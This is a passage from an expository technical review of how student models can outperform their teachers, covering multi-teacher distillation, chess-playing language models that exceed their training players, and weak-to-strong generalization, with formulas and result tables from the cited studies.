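Later researchers turned from classifiers to encoders, which convert a picture into features that other programs can use for many tasks. The best-known line of encoders with several teachers began with AM-RADIO. Its teachers were DFN CLIP, which matches pictures with text; DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled pictures; and SAM, which outlines objects. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent successor that learned from SigLIP2, DINOv3 and SAM3, which are newer models of the same three kinds.

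The teachers' features differ in size and meaning, so the student cannot copy them all directly. Instead, a small adapter for each teacher translates the student's features into that teacher's, as in *RADIO1D* (2026), a later model trained with the same recipe. The student's own features then only have to contain the information that the adapters need.

The training also has to stop one teacher from dominating. Each teacher summarises a picture as a direction in a space with many dimensions. SigLIP2's directions lie in a narrow cone and DINOv3's in a wide one, so the angles between the student's guesses and DINOv3's features tend to be larger. With $\theta$ for the angle between the student's summary and the teacher's, Ranzinger and colleagues use the loss

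$$L_{\text{angle}} = \frac{\theta^2}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average squared angle between the teacher's summaries and their mean direction. It was 0.69 for SigLIP2 and 2.19 for DINOv3. Without this correction, the student would learn to match DINOv3 at the expense of SigLIP2.

The next table compares the larger version of C-RADIOv4 with the best teacher on each test. Higher scores are better throughout.

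| Test | Best teacher | Its score | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures from class names alone (ImageNet) | SigLIP2 | 84.75 | 83.09 |
| Classifying pictures by their nearest neighbours (ImageNet) | SigLIP2 | 86.39 | 86.59 |
| Labelling pixels (ADE20k) | DINOv3 | 55.9 | 55.20 |
| Labelling pixels (VOC) | DINOv3 | 86.6 | 87.24 |
| Matching points on one object across views (NAVI) | DINOv3 | 64.4 | 63.44 |
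| Matching parts of different objects (SPair) | DINOv3 | 58.7 | 60.57 |
| Outlining objects described in words (SA-Co/Gold) | SAM3 | 54.1 | 44.7 |

On three of the seven tests, the student beats the best teacher for that test by 0.2 to 1.9 points. It falls slightly short on three others and far short on the remaining one. Size cannot explain the wins, because the student has 631 million parameters, while SigLIP2 has 1.2 billion and DINOv3 has 6.7 billion.

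In the outlining test, the student replaced only SAM3's encoder. It came close to the original on one set of ordinary photographs (45.9 against 47.3) but did much worse on sports equipment (46.5 against 65.5). In one picture, SAM3's own demonstration could not find a "person" with its original encoder but could with the student's. Ranzinger and colleagues suspect that a slight difference in the features pushed this query over a threshold. They also found that having SAM3 as a teacher gave the student a new skill but did not improve its scores on their other chosen tests.

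The student's gains over DINOv3 may come from removing noise rather than from combining teachers. DINOv3's features sometimes contain stray speckles, and SigLIP2's have flaws along the edges of the image. During training, the student and each teacher receive the image shifted by different random amounts, and the loss compares only the areas they share. The student cannot predict where a teacher's position-dependent flaws will fall, so it learns mainly the part of the features that depends on the image. A student trained on DINOv3 alone might gain as much from this, but Ranzinger and colleagues do not report results for one.

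The encoder's score on ADE20k rose from 52.75 in the previous version to 55.20 in the new one, which Ranzinger and colleagues attribute largely to a better teacher, DINOv3, and partly to better training. The choice of training pictures also matters. In *SigLino*, Chaybouti, Narayan and colleagues (2025) distilled SigLIP2 and DINOv3 into one encoder and found that the student learned much more per picture when they grouped similar pictures and sampled across the groups than when they sampled at random.

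UNIC, an image classification encoder that Naver Labs Europe presented in 2024, is a useful comparison because it was a student the same size as its teachers. The lab reported that it matched or outperformed the best teacher on each task.

### Adding weaker teachers

A developer who already has one excellent teacher might expect weaker ones to dilute it. Formont, Darrin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task-Agnostic Representations through Multi-Teacher Distillation*, found that they can help. Their students learn embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text, a picture or a molecule. For each teacher, a small network takes the student's embedding and predicts a range of likely values for the teacher's. Training makes the teacher's actual embedding as probable as possible under that prediction. They justify this with a bound that holds for any classification task:

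$$\Pr(C_S \neq C_T) \le 1 - e^{-h(T \mid S)}$$

$C_S$ and $C_T$ are the predictions of the best possible classifiers built on the student's and the teacher's embeddings. $h(T \mid S)$ measures how uncertain the teacher's embedding remains once the student's is known. As it falls towards zero, the two classifiers must agree more often. The bound explains why a student should keep what its teachers know, but not why the student would surpass them.

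For text, the strongest teacher had 7.1 billion parameters and averaged 89.0% on twelve classification tests. Adding three others, which averaged 86.7%, 75.6% and 74.0%, improved the student compared with using the strongest alone. Most of the gain may have come from the 86.7% teacher, which was nearly as good as the strongest. The student, with 109 million parameters, still averaged only 76.7% and scored below the best teacher on all twelve tests.

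The results for molecules are stronger. Formont and colleagues trained the same student on the same two million molecules with different sets of teachers, then used its embeddings to predict ten properties relevant to drugs. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Model | Average $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Strongest teacher | 0.459 |
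| Second-strongest teacher | 0.425 |
| Student of the strongest teacher | 0.405 |
| Student of the second-strongest teacher | 0.392 |
| Student of both | 0.449 |
| Student of all eight teachers | 0.476 |

The student fell well short of its teacher when it had only one, but outperformed the strongest teacher when it had all eight, even though four of the added teachers scored only 0.33 to 0.40 on their own. The student's size and data stayed the same across these runs, and the strongest teacher had trained on 77 million molecules. This is good evidence that combining teachers can help a student outperform the best single teacher. However, the final lead of 0.017 is small, given that scores on some properties varied by 0.1 or more between runs.

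The student beat the best teacher at predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat (0.739 against 0.670), but did worse at predicting its solubility in water (0.822 against 0.848) and its passage through a layer of intestinal cells (0.687 against 0.725).

Teachers probably help most when they have learned different things, as the multi-view theory also suggests. The eight molecule models had learned from different descriptions of a molecule, including text, graphs of its bonds and three-dimensional shapes. *The Professor* (2026) reports a similar pattern for image models on four collections. A second teacher helped a great deal with satellite pictures but very little with everyday objects, where it had learned little that the first had not. The study recommends measuring how often candidate teachers disagree before training begins, and choosing pairs that are both accurate and different.

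## A chess model that outplays the players it learned from

Teachers who make different mistakes can help a student even when nobody tells it which teacher to trust. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models to imitate weak human chess players, and two of the models became stronger than any player they had learned from. The models started from random weights, had no strong teacher, and were not told which moves were good, so the gain must have come from how they combined the players' moves. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence and prove when it can and cannot happen.

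### ChessFormer

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website, which recorded about a billion of them between January and October 2023. Lichess gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses, and an average player has about 1500. For each model, the researchers set a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500 and left out games by anyone rated higher. They named each model after its cap, such as ChessFormer 1000.

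Each model has 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in game records, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It never received the rules, the position of the pieces or the players' ratings. Training one model took 6 to 12 hours on Nvidia H100 hardware.

To measure a model's strength, Zhang and colleagues had it play 100 games against each of three settings of Stockfish, a leading chess program. They had already rated these settings at 1552, 1842 and 2142 on the Lichess scale through several hundred games against bots on the site. The model had five attempts at each move and lost the game if none was legal.

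The results depended on the temperature, the number in the softmax formula that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the model plays each move about as often as it predicts its players would. Near zero, it almost always plays the likeliest move. At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Neither beat its cap at high temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 only matched its players.

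Ratings of chess models need some caution. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) found five papers that estimate them, and no two use the same combination of rating system, opponents and number of games. Here the caps and the models' ratings are at least on the same scale. Stockfish's official estimates for the weakest and strongest of the three settings are also within 90 points of the Lichess figures. An error of that size would shrink ChessFormer 1300's lead of about 200 points, but would matter much less for ChessFormer 1000's lead of 450 or more.

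Maia, an earlier set of nine chess networks, had already shown the same effect. Each network learned from players in a narrow band of ratings. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains that each plays the move it predicts a human is most likely to make. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues noticed that every network plays above its band. They likened the weakest, which reached a rating of about 1500, to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and Malach (2024) name this result as the main inspiration for ChessFormer in *Transcendence*, a blog post with the same title as the paper.

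### Why exact imitation is not enough

Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$. Each move earns a reward, such as the chance of winning after it, and $R(f_i)$ is the player's average reward over all the positions tested. A student $\hat f$ transcends its $k$ teachers if

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is the best single teacher standard, so some players may still be better in some positions.

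Suppose that each teacher is equally likely to supply the move in any position. A perfect imitator with unlimited data then learns the average of the teachers' probabilities, and its reward is the average of their rewards:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A student that copies its teachers exactly, and draws its moves at random from the probabilities it has learned, can never beat the best of them. For example, if three teachers find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the student finds it 40% of the time.

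The student can do better by changing those probabilities after training. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ below 1 turns a learned probability $p(y)$ into

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

which makes common moves more common and rare moves rarer. Suppose there are seven legal moves, and every player chooses the best one 40% of the time and each of the six bad ones 10% of the time. The players are wrong more often than right, but the best move is still the commonest. Now suppose instead that they all tend towards the same blunder, which they play 50% of the time. They still find the best move 40% of the time, and the other five moves get 2% each. The table shows how often the student plays the best move.

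| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature near zero, the students almost always choose the move they learned to consider most probable, which amounts to a vote among the players they learned from. Zhang and colleagues call it a majority vote, although the winning move needs only more support than any other, not more than half. They prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the most common answer would beat the best teacher. Equally skilled players can therefore produce a perfect student or a hopeless one, depending on whether they make the same mistakes.

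### One noisy expert or many specialists

Zhang and colleagues describe two situations in which the vote must succeed. The first requires only one teacher, who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random. The example with scattered mistakes fits this case. With seven legal moves, a player who moves at random 70% of the time finds the best move 30% of the time on purpose and another 10% by luck. A student can take a vote among this player's many attempts and outvote the random ones.

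This result matters less when the teacher is an AI model, because a developer can lower the teacher's temperature too, and the noisy teacher then plays as well as its student. Human players have no such setting, which gives ChessFormer an advantage in the comparison. To outperform AI teachers run at low temperature, the student needs teachers that differ from one another, like the two in the earlier example whose average favoured an answer that neither would have given.

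The other situation has $k$ specialists, each perfect in one subject and guessing at random in all the rest. With $n$ possible answers, the student learns these probabilities:

$$p(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{kn}, \qquad p(\text{each wrong answer}) = \frac{k-1}{kn}$$

With ten specialists and 30 possible answers, the right answer has a probability of 13% and each wrong one 3%. If the test covers all ten subjects equally, every specialist scores 13% overall, while a student at low temperature scores 100%.

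But people rarely guess at random outside their subject. If the other nine specialists shared a misconception and each gave the same wrong answer 20% of the time, that answer would get 18% of the total and beat the right one. So whether voting works for AI teachers depends on how similar their errors are.

The chess experiment follows the theory only loosely. The proofs assume that every teacher could have chosen a move in every position, but after about move 15 nearly every position is new, so no group of players has chosen moves in it. The network must instead treat similar positions alike. Zhang and colleagues found that its internal signals group positions partly by which side is winning, which suggests that it treats similar positions alike to some extent.

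The model also writes its moves one character at a time, and the temperature acts on each character. If three knight moves have a probability of 20% each and one pawn move has 40%, the most likely first character is N, at 60%. The model then plays a knight move that is half as probable as the pawn move.

### Where the gain comes from

To find out which moves improved, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at near-zero temperature against the weakest of the three Stockfish settings. In each position, they drew 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and another 100 at 0.75, then used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

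| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's top move | Chose one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

A near-zero temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 points on average. The chance changed little in many positions but rose by more than five points in some. In one example, Black loses heavily unless a rook moves to a particular square, and the model assigns more probability to that move as the temperature falls.

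Voting should have this effect when players are mostly sensible but occasionally blunder, provided they don't all blunder in the same positions. The improvement adds up over a game, in which the model made 38 moves on average. The model still plays like an ordinary amateur. Even at its best, it chose Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time, and its average chance of winning stayed below half.

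A simpler test outside chess supports the theory more directly. Five simulated experts each used a distorted version of the correct rule to sort artificial data into ten classes. A student that learned from their mixed answers beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models on a reading test based on Wikipedia, but they did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

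### Why ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its players

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the games of stronger players are not varied enough. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, they argue, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. To test this, they measured how widely the players' moves spread in a position with $n$ legal moves:

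$$H(x) = \frac{-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)}{\log_2 n}$$

This normalised entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. In the examples above, it is 0.90 for scattered mistakes and 0.57 for the shared blunder. They sampled a million games for each cap and averaged the entropy over roughly 3,000 positions that each appeared more than 100 times. As they had expected, the average fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

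That is only weak evidence for the explanation. Positions that recur so often come mainly from openings and endgames, so the measure leaves out most of the middlegame, where many blunders happen. A wide spread is also not enough for a vote to succeed, because players who moved completely at random would score 1 and teach the student nothing.

All three models ended near 1500, so they might instead have reached a limit of their size or design. Size alone does not seem to be the limit. Frisoni and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the three ChessFormers on the games of individual grandmasters. They did the same with a fourth model, which had 50 million parameters and had learned from players of all ratings, and its copies played clearly better.

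However, the same experiment shows that such a model picks up little of a strong player's skill. The grandmasters had an average rating of 2817. Their best imitator scored 65.6%, counting a draw as half a win, against the weakest setting of Stockfish, officially estimated at about 1320. Illegal moves explain part of this, since a single one lost the game. When the researchers blocked them, the five best imitators averaged 77%.

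Maia has a similar problem with stronger players. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance* reports that networks trained on players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900 performed at 1411, 1434 and 1435 on 20,552 Lichess puzzles. Puzzle ratings differ from game ratings, but training on much better players made almost no difference. Much of strong players' advantage may come from working out moves in advance, which is hard to copy for a network that chooses its move immediately. If so, ChessFormer 1500 may have lost as much by imitating its players imperfectly as it gained from their vote.

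Zhang and colleagues write that denoising, their term for removing errors by voting, "does not offer any evidence" that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. In the worked example, every player finds the best move 40% of the time, and the student only plays it more often.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

Some of the same researchers later asked what else a student might gain from many teachers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a student can surpass its teachers, each with its own condition.

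| Mode | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | All the experts cover the same questions but make different mistakes | 100 experts who each know 20% of the facts yield a student above 80% |
| Selection | Experts write more about what they know | With enough experts who each know 1% or 10%, the student is nearly perfect |
| Generalization | No expert knows the answer, but the student can combine what different experts know | The student answers 34%, against 20% for a guessing rule |

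They tested these modes in an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. All the names were fictional, so the student could not know the answers from pretraining. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs from their own versions of the facts, some of them wrong, and the student, a language model, learned from those paragraphs. For denoising and selection, the student was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

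In the denoising test, each expert had a random 20% of the facts right and gave a wrong name of the same type for the rest, such as the wrong country. With 100 experts, about 20 give the right answer to each question, while the wrong answers are spread over many names. The student scored above 80% when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, it stayed close to the experts' 20%, as the proof about exact imitation predicts.

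Selection can work even at temperature 1, because the experts no longer contribute equally to every question. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of medical and legal questions, both score 50%. If each writes half the text in each field, an exact imitator also scores 50%. But if each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the imitator scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$.

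For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact imitator can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the expected reward of expert $a$ on question $x$ and $g_a(x)$ is the share of the text about it that $a$ wrote. On average, then, the better expert must write more. This is necessary but not sufficient. An expert who was both better and more talkative on every question would satisfy it, and the imitator would still fall short of that expert.

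In the experiment, the parameter $\alpha$ controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. An expert with accuracy $s$ in a subject wrote down each fact with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$. An expert who knew nothing about a subject therefore never wrote about it at $\alpha = 1$, but at $\alpha = 0.8$ wrote down a fifth of the facts and got them all wrong. The student became more accurate as $\alpha$ rose from 0.8 to 1.

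In an example of selection from chess, Frisoni and colleagues joined their five best grandmaster imitators into one model, with a router that learned to pick two of them at each layer. The joint model scored 15.0 points more than the model they had started from, compared with 11.5 for the best single imitator. It also beat a model trained on all the grandmasters' games together. Joint models of the same size did worse when their parts had trained on shuffled games instead of one player's each, so part of the gain came from choosing among distinct players. The joint model was still far weaker than any of the grandmasters.

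### Joining facts that no one expert holds

Generalization is a harder test because the student must answer questions that none of its teachers can. A student that succeeds exceeds the highest of the five standards of comparison, the share of questions that at least one teacher answers correctly. Abreu and colleagues used two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. For example, one expert might have learned who wrote a film, and another which award that writer received. Neither can answer which award the film's writer received, but a student of both could work it out.

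They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a one-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on paragraphs that stated single facts. To teach it the form of the questions, they added 80,000 two-hop examples in which one expert knew both facts. On questions that required combining facts from two experts, the student scored 34%. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type scores 20%, so only part of the 34% is evidence that the student combined facts. Rephrasing the paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%.

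A student can answer its training questions either by memorising each one or by learning to look up one fact and then another. Abreu and colleagues show that a learner that prefers the simplest solution will choose the look-up method if

$$N_{\text{two-hop}} \ge N_{\text{facts}} + c$$

where $c$ is the fixed cost of chaining two look-ups. Memorising needs an entry for every two-hop example, while chaining needs one for every single fact. Their training set had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so unless $c$ was large, such a learner would have chained the facts. The real student did so only some of the time.

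The model did much better after it was trained to name the film's writer before the award, scoring over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the intermediate answer turns generalization into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step. A student that can reason in writing may therefore not need an unusual ability to combine its teachers' knowledge.

Combining two facts in one step remains hard for many models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and other models fine-tuned on invented facts could not combine two of those facts without written reasoning, but could combine one with a natural fact. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose linking entity, the writer in the film example, never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard language-model design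 answered almost none of them. A modified design that feeds the linking entity back into the network answered nearly all of them when trained only to predict the answer. When it was trained on every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then fell.

Larger models do better at joining separate facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models stayed close to random guessing on simple two-hop questions about birth years, but some with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without writing any steps. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The questions used facts the models already knew, so the results show that a large model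 can do this, but not that the facts came from different teachers.

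## A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels

The ChessFormer models started from random weights, so they learned chess from their players. A large language model has already learned a great deal from pretraining before a teacher labels anything. It may know more about the task than the teacher does, and it can then learn what to do from rough labels. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than those labels. This happens often, sometimes by a wide margin, but most of the student's advantage comes from its own pretraining, and it usually does worse than the same model trained on true labels.

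### GPT-4 with a much weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the founding experiment at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the person. Each test involved three models:

- The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model that learns a task from true labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes.
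- The student is a larger pretrained model that learns from those labels alone.
- The ceiling model is the same larger model trained on true labels.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling model 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only equals its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. PGR doesn't account for how well the strong model did before fine-tuning. If the strong model could have scored 80 with a good prompt alone, training on the supervisor's labels lowered its score to 75, but the PGR would still be 0.5.

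All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared the same general design and pretraining data. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor was one of the small models in this family, not GPT-2 itself.

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. They turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions where random guessing scores 50%. In chess puzzles, the models had to find the best move. In reward modelling, they had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, using data from ChatGPT's training.

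| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Most successful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | An extra loss term that rewards the student's confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the models were close in size | Intermediate models between supervisor and student |
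| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the human preferences |

Burns and colleagues say in their summary of the language results that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. With their smallest supervisor and largest student, however, the median recovery was only about 25%. The confidence loss raised this to nearly 80%.

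Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less of it on chess. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the model could already find many good moves, and the supervisor's labels taught it to play bad ones.

Most of the trouble in chess came when the student was much stronger than its teacher, so Burns and colleagues tried smaller steps. The weakest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next. With two intermediate models, the largest students improved substantially. The same procedure helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

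### The confidence loss

Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards the supervisor's answer even when the student's own answer is better. The confidence loss mixes the two answers into one target. Let $q$ be the supervisor's probability for "yes" and $p$ the student's. The loss is

$$L = -\big[\,r\log p + (1-r)\log(1-p)\,\big], \qquad r = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,\hat p$$

where $\hat p$ is the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0, and $\alpha$ is the weight on that answer. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training and then stays there.

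Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. At full weight, the target is $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.85$, so the confidence loss slightly raises the student's probability of "yes". Ordinary fine-tuning would have used a target of 0.4 and pushed the student towards "no".

This works only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. Burns and colleagues found that the loss helped little, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. The loss also uses a little outside information. They knew that half the true answers were "yes", so they set the rounding threshold to make half the answers in each batch "yes". This balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, but a significant difference for a few.

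### How much the student copies

The students of Burns and colleagues often agreed with their supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, before the student had seen every label once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but this is not a fair method because finding the peak requires true labels.

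Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to predict, at least from a limited number of examples.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising a superhuman model might be harder than their experiments suggest. First, a model pretrained on vast amounts of human writing may be good at predicting human mistakes, so it could easily learn to reproduce them. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small language models. The second reason is leakage from pretraining. GPT-4 was pretrained on text by people who could do the tasks well, and probably on some close variants of the questions. Nobody has written similar examples of superhuman work, so a future model's best abilities may be harder to bring out.

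They tested the effect of leakage with image models. The supervisor was AlexNet, and the students used features from DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. They trained only a final classifier on these features, using AlexNet's labels. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Student's features | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap to AlexNet (ResNet-50) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
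| Larger gap to AlexNet (ViT-B/8) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Good features are therefore enough for weak-to-strong generalization, even if the student saw no correct answers in pretraining. However, the student with the better features fell further short of its potential.

### Why disagreement can be an improvement

A student can beat its only supervisor only by disagreeing with it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under certain conditions, the student improves by at least the amount of this disagreement, which they call misfit. Their theorem concerns tasks where the answer is a number. Write $f^*$ for the true answers, $f_w$ for the weak supervisor's and $f_s$ for the student's, and let $d(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of answers. Then

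$$d(f_s, f^*) \;\le\; d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_s, f_w)$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in it. This holds if the student keeps its pretrained features fixed and trains only a final linear layer.
- The true function is in that set.
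- The student finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's over all possible inputs, which in practice would take unlimited data.

Suppose the input $x$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the true answer is always $x$. The supervisor answers 2 both times, so it is right for 2 and wrong for 1. The student can only learn answers of the form $ax$, so it cannot copy the supervisor. It gets closest with $a = 1.2$, which gives the answers 1.2 and 2.4. The student's average squared error is 0.1, lower than the supervisor's 0.5 because the student cannot represent the supervisor's mistake. The difference of 0.4 equals the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's.

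The proof treats each function as a point in space. The student's function is the point in its set that lies nearest to the supervisor's. Expanding the square gives

$$d(f_w, f^*) = d(f_s, f^*) + d(f_s, f_w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^* - f_s)(f_s - f_w)\big]$$

The last term cannot be negative. If it were, moving a little way from $f_s$ towards $f^*$ would give a function closer to the supervisor. That function would still be in the set, because the set is convex, so $f_s$ would not have been the nearest point. Dropping the last term and rearranging gives the theorem.

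The gain depends on the student having better features than the supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models so that the stronger one supervised the weaker, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The larger model was not always the stronger one. When they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five with 250 each, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer network and no longer benefited from the smaller network's labels.

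They also prove a version for a student that has limited data and can only approximate the true function, which adds error terms to the bound. These terms can be large. In a test on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, they trained a student with each of eight supervisors. The simple theorem limits a student's error to its supervisor's error minus the misfit. These limits ranged from 0.90 to 1.20, but the students' errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24, and every student exceeded its limit. The supervisor with the lowest limit produced the best student, so the calculation may help developers choose among supervisors if they have enough true labels to measure each one's error. The theorem does not cover classification, so it does not apply to the yes-or-no tasks of Burns and colleagues.

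### Stopping before the mistakes

A student that can copy its supervisor exactly can still outperform it if training stops early. Medvedev and colleagues proved this in 2025 for random-feature networks, which have one hidden layer of fixed random weights and learn only how to combine its outputs. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) extends the analysis. The supervisor is trained perfectly on the true answers, so its only weakness is having too few neurons. The student is much wider, and in the 2026 paper it is infinitely wide.

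The student's predictions start at zero and gradually approach the supervisor's. One can split the supervisor's predictions into patterns, and after training time $t$ the student has learned a fraction

$$1 - e^{-\psi_i t}$$

of pattern $i$. The rate $\psi_i$ is higher for simple patterns than for complicated ones. Suppose the true pattern has a rate of 1 and most of the supervisor's mistakes are in patterns with a rate of 0.01. At $t = 5$, the student has learned 99% of the true pattern as the supervisor presents it, but only 5% of the mistakes. With unlimited training time, it would learn them all and end up no better than its supervisor.

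Even with early stopping, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's, if errors are scaled so that always answering zero has an error of 1. For example, suppose the truth is a single pattern and the supervisor's error is 0.1. Of this, 0.09 comes from false patterns and 0.01 from reproducing the true pattern at only 90% of its strength. Stopping at the right time can remove nearly all the false patterns, but the student cannot learn the missing 10%, so an error of 0.01 remains, which is the square of the supervisor's error.

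By the same rule, a student whose supervisor has an error of 0.9 can reach 0.81 at best, so a very poor supervisor can help only a little. Oliveira and Paquette show that a student can come within a constant factor of the limit when the truth has a single level of complexity, if their approximation describes the real networks accurately. When the truth combines simple and complicated patterns, the student may need to stop training at a different time for each, and the improvement can be smaller.

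### What each model contributes

Both explanations concern which mistakes the student avoids. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also ask where the student's correct answers come from. In their simplest case, both models use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. A student with a suitable penalty can beat a supervisor whose penalty was too small, but never one whose penalty was at or above its best value. A student whose features suit the task can beat even a perfectly tuned supervisor, and the features help more the more closely they match the true pattern.

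Their most interesting case gives each model a different part of the knowledge. They compare it to holding a conversation in a new language. Vocabulary and grammar are fairly easy to learn but specific to that language, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful in any language. The true answer is the sum of an easy part and a hard part:

$$y = g_e(x \cdot \beta_e) + g_h(x \cdot \beta_h)$$

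$\beta_e$ and $\beta_h$ are the input directions that matter for the easy and hard parts, and $g_e$ and $g_h$ are fixed functions. After one training step on true answers, the supervisor's weights respond to the easy direction but not to the hard one. The student already responds to the hard direction because of its pretraining, and after one training step on the supervisor's labels it responds to both.

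The student therefore combines what the supervisor taught it with something the supervisor never learned. Moniri and Hassani prove this only for the student's weights and do not prove that its final error is lower. They also warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard part.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues looked for this kind of complementary knowledge in real language models. They paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion), and trained the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. The table gives average accuracy.

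| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before fine-tuning | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the model trained on true labels got right | 89.2% |

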